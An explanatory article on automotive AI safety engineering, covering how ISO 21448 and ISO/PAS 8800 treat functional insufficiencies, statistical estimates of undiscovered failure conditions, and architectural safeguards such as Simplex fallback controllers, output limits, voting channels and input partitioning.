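# Architectural measures for mitigating functional insufficiencies of AI systems discovered only after deployment

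## What functional insufficiencies are and why some appear only in operation

An AI system can cause harm even when no part of it has broken. Its designers may have left a situation out of the specification, or its training data may contain too few examples of it. Engineers in the car industry call such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency. Testing reveals many of these insufficiencies, but others appear only after release, when the same model is already running in thousands of products and a corrected version may be months away.

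In the meantime, limiting the harm depends largely on the product's architecture, or how its parts are arranged. This includes whether anything checks the model's output and whether the manufacturer can remotely restrict the conditions of use. Engineers have to make these choices before release, without knowing what will go wrong.

Road vehicles have the most developed vocabulary for the problem. Most of it comes from two documents of the International Organization for Standardization: ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers cite as ISO 21448, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which they cite as ISO/PAS 8800. (PAS stands for "publicly available specification".)

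### A detector with nothing wrong with it

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the 2024 specification to one example, a neural network that finds traffic signs in pictures from a car's camera. Software first cleans up each picture. The network then draws a box around every sign and names it, and the results go into a database of nearby objects that the car's decision-making software uses. The network has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's planned path. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds.

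If this car drives through a stop sign because dead pixels have ruined the picture, the cause is a fault, since a part has broken. A programming error that swaps the labels of two signs is also a fault, because the software departs from its design. But if the camera is clean and the code is correct, and the network fails to detect a sign that fog has faded to a grey smudge, the cause is a functional insufficiency. No part is broken, and the network is doing what its training made it do.

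Fog is the hard case in Hawkins's example. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across four levels of fog, from none to high. This score, out of 1, combines how many signs the network finds, how many it reports wrongly and how well its boxes fit. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen network held 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. As one response, Hawkins mentions renegotiating the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. That would narrow its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system.

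ISO (2022) recognises two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers specified, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. The fog case is an example of the second kind. ISO notes that either kind can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

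The distinction between faults and insufficiencies is not sharp. ISO acknowledges that insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which are errors in the design rather than random breakdowns. In practice, engineers look for the two differently. In fault analysis, they assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. They would not find the problem with a network that fails in fog this way, because the network is still working as designed.

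### From thin data to a collision

Several steps lead from the original shortcoming to a crash, starting with a limit in the data, the model or the specification. In Hawkins's example, too few of the roughly 52,000 pictures from German roads show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. Without these, the network might have learned to recognise signs poorly in heavy rain. That weakness would be the insufficiency, and it would do no harm on a dry day.

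The weakness can lead to harm only when a triggering condition, a circumstance in the world, activates it. Here that would be the downpour. The network then gives a wrong output, reporting no sign where there is one. This contributes to hazardous behaviour of the encompassing system, the whole product around the AI system, and the car does not brake. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether another car is coming and whether its driver swerves in time.

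A single wrong output is rarely enough to cause a hazard. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, criticised the basic model in ISO 21448 for lacking the concepts to express this. If a detector misses an obstacle in one frame, the car can brake slightly harder a moment later. If the misses continue, eventually no braking is hard enough to prevent a collision. They therefore proposed describing hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as how long in total the detector loses an obstacle during an approach.

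This matters for Hawkins's 95% requirement. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a network could meet it while missing one frame in twenty at every sign, which is probably harmless, or while missing every frame at one sign in twenty, which is not. Hawkins does leave it to the system architect to set how many detections each sign needs. Errors caused by a triggering condition such as fog tend to occur in consecutive frames, because the condition persists from one frame to the next.

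The chain also shows why architecture can help with problems that nobody has identified. Adding foggy pictures to the training data helps with little besides fog, while a check further along the chain depends less on the cause. Hawkins mentions using the car's GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is, as a guard against false detections. The same check could catch a sign that was missed because of fog or for a reason no engineer had thought of. It would not catch a temporary sign that is missing from the map.

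### Why testing cannot empty the unknown hazardous group

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by two questions: do the engineers know about the scenario, and does it lead to hazardous behaviour? For the stop-sign detector the four groups might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Dense fog, after tests have shown that the detector fails in it | A clear approach in daylight |
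| **Unknown** | An untried mix of glare, rain and a damaged sign that defeats the detector | An untried mix that the detector handles |

SOTIF, the "safety of the intended functionality", is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the unknown hazardous group as small as possible. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as reducing that group until no unreasonable risk is left. The group therefore doesn't have to be empty, as long as the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is acceptable.

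A small group of scenarios does not guarantee a small risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of a group in ISO 21448 represents the number of scenarios, not the danger they pose. One unknown scenario that happens every week can pose more risk than a thousand that almost never happen. Engineers can evaluate the risk of known scenarios individually, but they have to use statistical testing for unknown ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for measuring the size of the hazardous set.

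Hawkins's example shows why it is hard to test everything. It describes the detector's surroundings by six features, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset covers 43 classes of sign, so there are 74,304 pairings of a sign class with a set of conditions, but only about 52,000 pictures. Some pairings cannot occur in reality, and synthetic pictures can fill many of the gaps. However, Hawkins calls the list of features simplified, and adding snow, which it omits, at three levels would triple the total.

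A longer list would not solve the problem either, because engineers can only include what they have thought of, and the world changes after they finish. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, stress that operational data can differ considerably from development data, and that system requirements change over time because the real world does. They did not expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex, whose behaviour depends on both their training data and the data they receive in use. A network can return a confident answer even when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data.

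Some insufficiencies also appear only in operation because the conditions that trigger them are rare. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives 200 miles a day and meets a certain triggering condition once in a million miles on average. The fleet would meet the condition about every five days, while ten test cars driving the same daily distance per car would meet it about once in 500 days. Customers will therefore come across many insufficiencies before test drivers do, even when the manufacturer has tested conscientiously.

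### How three standards divide the work

The oldest of the three standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. According to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety vocabulary*, it does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when it has no faults. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in functions that depend on complex sensors and software to interpret the car's surroundings. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the system.

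ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a car that use AI. In the running example, dead pixels fall under ISO 26262, and the danger of a car that cannot recognise signs in fog falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network itself, including its safety requirements, its data and the architecture around it. It also covers some uses of AI that ISO 21448 does not, and ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a similar case, an AI model that estimates a battery's state of charge, and finds ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a system without complex sensors.

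A team that looks only for faults can miss risks, as an example from the chipmaker Qualcomm shows. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In one scenario, a car on an ordinary road beside the motorway wrongly places itself on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The fault analysis gave this hazard the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, partly because the driver remains responsible. The analysis under ISO 21448 gave the same severity and controllability scores, but under that standard they were enough to require an assessment of the residual risk.

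*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. This gap seems serious, since Hawkins's 95% figure is only as reliable as the vehicle-level analysis behind it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) judges both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, as due for revision.

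### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of designers

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on the assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for ISO to prescribe in detail what makes a product safe enough.

Clause 10 concerns the choice of AI technologies and of architectural and development measures. According to its objectives, which Hawkins reproduces, designers should identify measures that fulfil the safety requirements before deployment. They should also identify architectural measures to mitigate "residual functional insufficiencies of the AI system revealed after deployment".

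The second objective is unusual because a designer cannot choose a remedy for a problem that nobody has found. The measures therefore have to work against whole classes of problem or allow the manufacturer to act later. Hawkins's worked example does not show how to do this, because it ends with verification before release. However, its image clean-up stage can reject pictures that are too dark or too noisy, and a rejection could send the car into a safe state. This would protect against every insufficiency that such pictures trigger, including undiscovered ones.

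Clause 14 covers measures during operation. Its headings cover technical safety measures, guidance on safe use, field data collection, field risk evaluation and countermeasures, and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment share one heading. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification requires a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and fresh approval for any modified AI system before it returns to use.

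### Seconds, days and months

How quickly each of these measures takes effect determines how many miles the cars drive with the problem still present, but the headings of Clause 14 do not sort the measures by speed.

Some measures act within seconds and without human help. A runtime monitor checks the AI system's inputs, internal state or outputs while it runs. If it finds a problem, the car can enter a degraded mode, such as a lower top speed, or hand control to a fallback, which may be a simpler controller or a person. The fallback may aim for a minimal risk condition, often a stopped vehicle. In an example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues, if the system's confidence that the car is inside its ODD drops below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with an alert to the driver and controlled braking.

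Other measures take hours or days, because people have to notice a pattern through field monitoring (collecting and analyzing data from cars in use) and decide what to do. They can then impose an interim restriction, such as a ban on driving in dense fog until a repair is ready.

The repair usually takes weeks or months. Engineers have to gather data, retrain the network, and check the new version for regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. They then have to get the new version approved.

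In the invented fleet, cars drive 12 million miles during a repair that takes 60 days. A triggering condition that a car meets once in a million miles would occur about 12 times. If the manufacturer restricts operation after two days, and the restriction works, the expected number falls to 0.4. A monitor can reduce either figure further, depending on its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of hazardous errors that the runtime measures catch. At 90% coverage, the expected number of dangerous encounters falls from 12 to 1.2 without the restriction and from 0.4 to 0.04 with it.

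The 90% figure deserves suspicion because it is an average over many kinds of error, and the monitor may do far worse on the one that matters. If the monitor uses the same camera as the network, the same fog can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The monitor might then catch almost nothing, and the fleet would depend on the restriction.

Each of these responses depends on something already built into the car. A monitor needs a source of information that does not fail when the network does, which may mean another sensor. A restriction on driving in fog needs a way to measure fog and a limit that the manufacturer can change remotely. Without these, the manufacturer may have to either take all 1,000 cars off the road or leave them running.

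## Estimating what is still undiscovered at release

How much a manufacturer should spend on monitors, extra sensors and remote limits depends on how much risk remains when testing ends. Engineers can estimate how often customers will encounter triggering conditions that testing never revealed, even though they cannot list those conditions. They base the estimate on how far the test cars drove without trouble and how often the same problem recurred.

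### What a clean test record proves

If test cars drive n miles without a hazardous event, the true rate may still be above zero, because the clean record could be luck. Let r be the chance of a hazardous event in any one mile, and assume that miles are independent. The chance of n clean miles is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) for small r. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which n clean miles would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a million clean miles, the true rate could still plausibly be three events per million miles.

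*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% figure means only that a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance if the failure rate were above the bound. It is not the probability that the car is safe. To estimate that probability, engineers need a prior, which describes how likely they thought each failure rate was before the test. The paper suggests that they specify only the prior beliefs they can justify, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and then calculate with the most pessimistic prior that fits those beliefs.

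The 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applied the clean-record calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a manufacturer would need them to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same test for reported crashes, which are far more common, would take that fleet only a month.

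A fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and it must then drive farther to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate similar to human drivers' to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion miles. They considered these figures optimistic, partly because they had treated the human rate as fixed, although it had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

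Fleets have grown since 2016, so the time needed to drive enough miles is less of an obstacle than it was. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under four years, but customers would be driving those miles after release.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 contains a more general form of the same formula. The required distance is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. They report that ISO's example uses 67% confidence, which requires little more than a third of the distance needed for 95%. The system fails the test if a hazardous event occurs before the required distance is completed. Engineers cannot make up for the event by driving further, because that would give a bad system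 extra chances to pass by luck.

### What repeated encounters reveal

Engineers cannot tell from the rule of three alone how much safer the car would become if they fixed every problem found in testing. They also need to know whether the hazardous encounters had a few causes or many.

Suppose engineers sort 100 hazardous encounters from test drives by triggering condition and find that 30 conditions appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will involve a new condition is then 30/100, or 30%. If the engineers set aside each encounter in turn and compared it with the other 99, they would find a new condition in 30 of the 100 cases. The same rate is a reasonable estimate for the next encounter because it is in nearly the same position, compared with 100 earlier encounters instead of 99.

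The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, gives the formula as f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of observations. The observations must be independent and come from the same distribution. The error is on the order of 1/√N, or about ten percentage points for 100 observations, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that nothing is left to discover.

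### Ten causes or a thousand

Two hypothetical cars each have one hazardous encounter per million miles. The first has ten undiscovered triggering conditions and meets each once per 10 million miles. The second has 1,000 and meets each once per billion miles. Both manufacturers test for 100 million miles and repair everything they find.

| | Ten conditions | 1,000 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hazardous encounters during the test | 100 | 100 |
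| Conditions found | practically all | about 95 |
| Conditions seen exactly once | practically none | about 90 |
| Estimated chance that the next encounter is new | about 0% | about 90% |
| Encounters per million miles after the repairs | practically 0 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the chance of missing any particular condition is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. In the second it is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. After 95 repairs, the second manufacturer's car still has a hazardous encounter every 1.1 million miles.

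If the invented fleet consists of cars like the second one, it met a hazardous condition every five days before the repairs and meets one about every 5.5 days now. Nearly every encounter involves a different condition, since the fleet would meet any particular one only about once in 14 years. Waiting for customers to find the problems would not help much either, because the fleet would need to drive 2.3 billion miles, which would take more than 31 years, to encounter 90% of the original thousand conditions.

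The example is scaled down from one by Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety. His slides for a NASA workshop compared 100 "surprises", each occurring once in 100 million miles, with 100,000 that each occur once in 100 billion. In the second case, a billion miles of testing reveal 1% of the surprises, and fixing them raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because many rare events together make up a large share of the total. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that when surprises are heavy-tailed, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to detect when it was facing a surprise.

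### Whether real driving has a heavy tail

The argument depends on whether the distribution is heavy-tailed, an empirical question that cannot be settled by arithmetic. Koopman's slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore argue that testers should check ordinary driving as well as rare cases.

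A crash on an ordinary road can still have a rare cause. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that a combination may be new even when each part of it is familiar. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a portable one, but the car has to wait for the road worker to turn the sign. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that any mistake by the car must involve one, equipment defects aside. That definition is too broad to settle the dispute, since it would fit a car with ten problems as well as a car with a thousand, so the useful evidence is whether the failures repeat.

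Counting repeats requires deciding which conditions are the same, and that decision greatly affects the result. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided recordings from body-worn motion sensors into states, first by activity alone, which gave 14 states, and then also by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which gave 78. Finer divisions left a larger share of states with too little data. With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in the diagnoses of 275 hospital admissions.

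The 95% figure is weak evidence about driving, and it results partly from dividing small datasets into many pieces. For an architect, a sensible rule is to count two encounters as the same condition if one repair would have prevented both. Fog at dawn and fog at dusk would then be one condition only if the same new training data fixed both.

A real car probably has a mixture of common and rare conditions. Suppose half of the original danger comes from five common conditions and half from 500 rare ones. After 100 million test miles and all the repairs, the encounter rate falls by a little more than half, to one per 2.2 million miles. Progress is much slower after that, so an engineer who extrapolated from the early improvement would badly overestimate the benefit of further testing.

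### Where the estimates break down

Both methods assume that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive. If the test cars never drove in snow, n is zero for every triggering condition that involves snow, and the rule of three gives no bound on those conditions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as driving. A measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate in use.

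The assumption of independence fails too, because one foggy morning can affect many cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures call for more further testing than failures that are spread out. Correlation can distort the Good-Turing estimate even more. If test cars in the 1,000-condition case drive in pairs, and each condition they encounter always affects both cars, then no condition appears exactly once. The estimate is therefore zero, although more than 90% of the conditions are still undiscovered. Counting each shared episode as one encounter removes this error. *Just Wing It* (2024) develops an estimator for subtler dependence, in which each observation depends on the one before.

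Even a perfect estimate goes out of date. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) called RAND's calculation dated and warned that every software update, which might come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. So could every change in the cars' surroundings. If the hypothetical fleet restarted its count after each weekly update, it would never have more than 1.4 million miles of relevant experience. A week without events would support an upper bound of only about two events per million miles, which is twice the rate in the example before any repairs.

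Restarting road testing from zero is too strict for most updates, which leave much of the car's behaviour unchanged. But Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour significantly. Manufacturers commonly replay recorded drives through new software to avoid repeating the road tests. This works only if the sensors stay the same, because a new or repositioned camera would have recorded different data.

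### Getting more from fewer miles

Several recent frameworks aim to estimate the risk without hundreds of millions of test miles. Each replaces some of the driving with an assumption that engineers must justify.

Liu and colleagues use simulated traffic in which dangerous events are much more common than on real roads. At each moment, the software picks the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger and makes it more likely to do something dangerous. It then uses importance sampling to correct for the exaggeration. If a driver would naturally cut in once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated driver does so once in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

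*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashes once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found problems they had not known to look for, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

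The correction works only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. In the simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in records from Michigan. This match is limited evidence of realism, because the method adjusts the simulated drivers' error rates until the crashes match real statistics. The tests also covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, so they could not have revealed a problem like the one Hawkins's sign detector has with fog.

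Another option is to measure the parts of the car separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's method for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams, gives a simplified example with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to react is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same figure, so the framework estimates that measuring the sensors separately reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100.

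Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in the 1,000 encounters, the data alone would still be consistent, by the rule of three, with joint failures in up to 3 encounters per 1,000, about 270 times the calculated figure. To rely on the lower figure, engineers need good reasons to think that no common-cause failure affects two of the sensors, and an unknown triggering condition could cause such a failure.

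Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road testing, including simulation and redundancy, and concluded that none could fully replace it. They considered extrapolating from near misses to collisions one of the more promising methods. In earlier studies, it had needed far less driving and had agreed with accident statistics, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured a near miss. The method also seems less useful for a detector that works perfectly until it misses a pedestrian altogether, because there may be no near misses to extrapolate from.

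### Repairs or general protection

If most hazardous encounters in testing are repeats, repairing known cases one by one can remove most of the danger, provided that the repairs work. They may not; Koopman cites a report that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. If most encounters are new, even perfect repairs remove little of the danger, and the architect needs protection that does not depend on knowing the cause. In the 1,000-condition case, a general safeguard with only 10% diagnostic coverage would reduce the danger slightly more than all 95 repairs.

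Before release, the architect rarely has enough hazardous encounters to tell the two situations apart. The ten test cars from the earlier example would have one about every 500 days. Engineers can instead apply the Good-Turing estimate to smaller errors, such as missing a sign for a few frames before detecting it. These errors are far more common, but they may not have the same causes as crashes.

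Waiting for better data is risky because the manufacturer can usually update software after release but cannot easily add a sensor to cars it has already sold. Unless there is good evidence that failures repeat, it is safer to design for the heavy tail. Even then, a general safeguard helps only if it reacts to situations that the AI system handles badly, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in those situations.

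## Choosing an architecture that limits unknown errors

A model that is confidently wrong gives no warning, so another part of the car has to catch its errors. In the simplest design, which aviation engineers call single-channel, nothing checks the model, so it has to meet the whole safety requirement alone. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, doubt that this is acceptable unless the safety requirements are minimal, because engineers have no generally accepted way to work out how often such a model will fail.

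Four main patterns make the car less dependent on the model:

| Pattern | What engineers must trust | Cost in availability | Unforeseen errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple controller takes over | The monitor, the switch, the simple controller and their inputs | Needless takeovers | Any that lead towards a danger the monitor can measure in time |
| A checker limits outputs | The limits and the measurements behind them | Tight limits also block correct outputs | Extreme outputs, whatever the cause |
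| Diverse channels vote | The voter and the independence of the channels | Needless braking when channels disagree | Those that affect only one channel |
| A router partitions inputs | The router, and each channel on its share of inputs | No function where a channel is missing | Those on inputs that the router keeps from the model |

The standards offer such patterns as options. Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has headings for architectural redundancy, out-of-distribution data and monitoring of the environment, but the annex is informative, so manufacturers do not have to follow it. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers safety-related equipment in general. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it unchanged under the same title.

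TR 5469 describes methods without requiring them. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements, including some on architecture, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. BSI says the requirements are needed because existing functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. TS 22440 was still in draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3, a set of examples.

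### Many causes, few consequences

A car's neural network might fail to detect a van parked across the lane because of glare, an unusual paint job or something no engineer has thought of. A separate device that measures the distance to the nearest solid object gives the same reading whatever the cause, and the car can use it to brake.

A check on consequences can catch errors that nobody anticipated. A car might have 1,000 undiscovered triggering conditions, but most of them would lead to the car getting too close to something, and engineers can define "too close" without listing the conditions.

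Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system for American fighter jets, predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent. It does not have to determine whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument.

The distance check protects only against the consequences engineers chose to measure. If a car drives through a stop sign at an empty junction, the check does nothing because nothing is too close. If a lorry then approaches from the side, the check has to predict where the lorry will be, and by then braking may no longer help.

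### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture to protect a system from errors in a complex controller by keeping a simple one in reserve. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's normal flight controller ran sophisticated software written for it, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

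In a Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple controller as backup. Many times a second, a monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety after the complex controller's next command. If not, a switch blocks the command and hands control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. At speed v, with reaction delay t and deceleration a, the car needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 18 metres, so the switch must happen before an obstacle is closer than that. At 60 miles an hour, the distance is about 65 metres.

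The formula depends on the road's grip but not on the cause of the complex controller's error. If rain halves the deceleration, the car needs about 33 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, and a monitor designed for a dry road would switch 15 metres too late.

Assuming the worst is safe but makes the car less useful. A driver who leaves a two-second gap at 60 miles an hour is 54 metres behind the car in front. A monitor that treated that car as a stationary obstacle would brake in ordinary traffic even on a dry road. The monitor can allow for the stopping distance of the car in front, but then engineers have to trust its measurement of that car's speed.

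A manufacturer might try to regain some performance by letting an AI model estimate the grip and substituting a worst-case value whenever the model is too uncertain. Fenn and colleagues call this value overriding and point out that it depends on trustworthy uncertainty estimates. A model that confidently mistook black ice for wet tarmac would not trigger the override.

Aviation engineers call a design "runtime assurance" when a trusted monitor can switch from a complex function to a trusted alternative. ASTM International covers such designs in its standard F3269. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. Part of the appeal of runtime assurance is lower cost, because engineers can develop the complex function only to level C and reserve level A for the monitor, the switch and the alternative.

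Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, citing work on Auto GCAS, but they are less sure about using it with AI. Current practice would require engineers to develop the AI function to at least level C, to detect all its failure conditions in all operating conditions, and to show that none of these failures can make the monitor fail. Keeping the monitor separate could in principle satisfy the last requirement, but they find it unclear whether anyone can satisfy the other two. A monitor that detects only some failures still reduces the risk, but under these rules it would not justify developing the AI function less rigorously.

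Small design choices can easily undo the separation between a monitor and the network it checks. If a monitor for Hawkins's sign detector used the same cleaned-up pictures as the network, an error in the clean-up software could mislead both. Engineers would have to either develop the clean-up software as rigorously as the monitor or give the monitor the raw pictures.

### Limits on outputs

A checker can also leave the model in control and restrict its commands. ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls this a safety cage, in which conventional software calculates a range of acceptable outputs and cuts off anything outside it. At 70 miles an hour, for example, a checker might limit sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, which rules out any turn with a radius below about 330 metres. This prevents a violent swerve, whatever the cause, but not a gentle drift into the next lane, which stays well within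 the limit.

Tighter limits catch more errors but leave the model less to do. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, simple limits can restrict a model so much that the system behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI.

Fixed limits also don't account for momentum, so a car can be heading for a wall even though every command it receives is within the limits. Barrier functions, a method from control theory, account for the car's state, including its position and speed. They allow only commands that keep the car in states from which it can always avoid danger, provided that the physical model and its assumptions are correct.

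Some corrections work only when the model's output is already mostly right. Fenn and colleagues describe software that enlarges the box a network draws around each object. The larger box provably contains the whole object, as long as the original box is no less accurate than those in training. The software can't correct for a pedestrian the network misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

### Channels that vote

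In a redundant design, two or more channels do the same job and a voter compares their results. Suppose two channels make errors independently, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and reports a non-existent pedestrian once every 10,000 miles. If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses one pedestrian in a million but brakes unnecessarily once every 5,000 miles. If it brakes only when both channels agree, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses about two pedestrians in 1,000, which is worse than using one channel. Majority voting among three channels, as in BMW's example, reduces both kinds of error.

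A voter that compares two channels does not require engineers to define danger in advance. If the channels read a sign differently, the voter detects a problem that a distance check or a steering limit would miss. It cannot detect an error that both channels make in the same way. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity between channels and suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors, or a different formulation of the problem.

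### Keeping inputs away from the model

Input partitioning restricts which inputs reach the model. Fenn and colleagues discuss a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Neural networks produce the advice for most inputs, but a router sends the kinds of input on which the networks performed poorly during development to a lookup table. The designers used formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to show that the table and the networks agree where they should.

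This lookup table could in principle do the whole job, so the main reason to use the networks is to save memory and power, not to improve safety. Engineers still have to develop the networks as rigorously as they would without this pattern, because nothing else checks the networks on the inputs they handle. If either channel stops working, the drone loses collision advice for the inputs that channel handles.

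Protection against unknown errors depends on how engineers draw the boundary. If the router diverts only the inputs on which the model has failed, every undiscovered weakness remains. The router can also divert unfamiliar inputs by admitting only those from regions that engineers have tested thoroughly. This is feasible for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are a handful of numbers such as distance and speed. A camera picture contains millions of numbers, and according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, simple boundaries are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data of systems with such complex inputs. A car that diverted foggy pictures would also have to do without its sign detector, because there is no lookup table for reading signs in fog.

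### A coverage target for each class of error

Burton's causal model offers a way to judge whether a combination of measures is enough. In this model, a wrong output becomes a safety failure only if the steps that follow do not compensate for it. Burton describes four kinds of measure that can do so during operation:

- Engineers can extend the model so that it estimates its own uncertainty or flags unusual inputs.
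- They can check its outputs for plausibility, for example by rejecting a pedestrian who appears to move ten metres between frames.
- They can calculate the answer again with another algorithm or sensor, such as a radar that looks for pedestrians the camera missed.
- They can change something outside the AI system, for example by making the car drive more slowly in bad weather.

Slowing down is the only one of these measures that does not depend on detecting an error. In the braking example, reducing the speed from 30 to 20 miles an hour cuts the stopping distance from 18 metres to about 8, whatever error the model makes.

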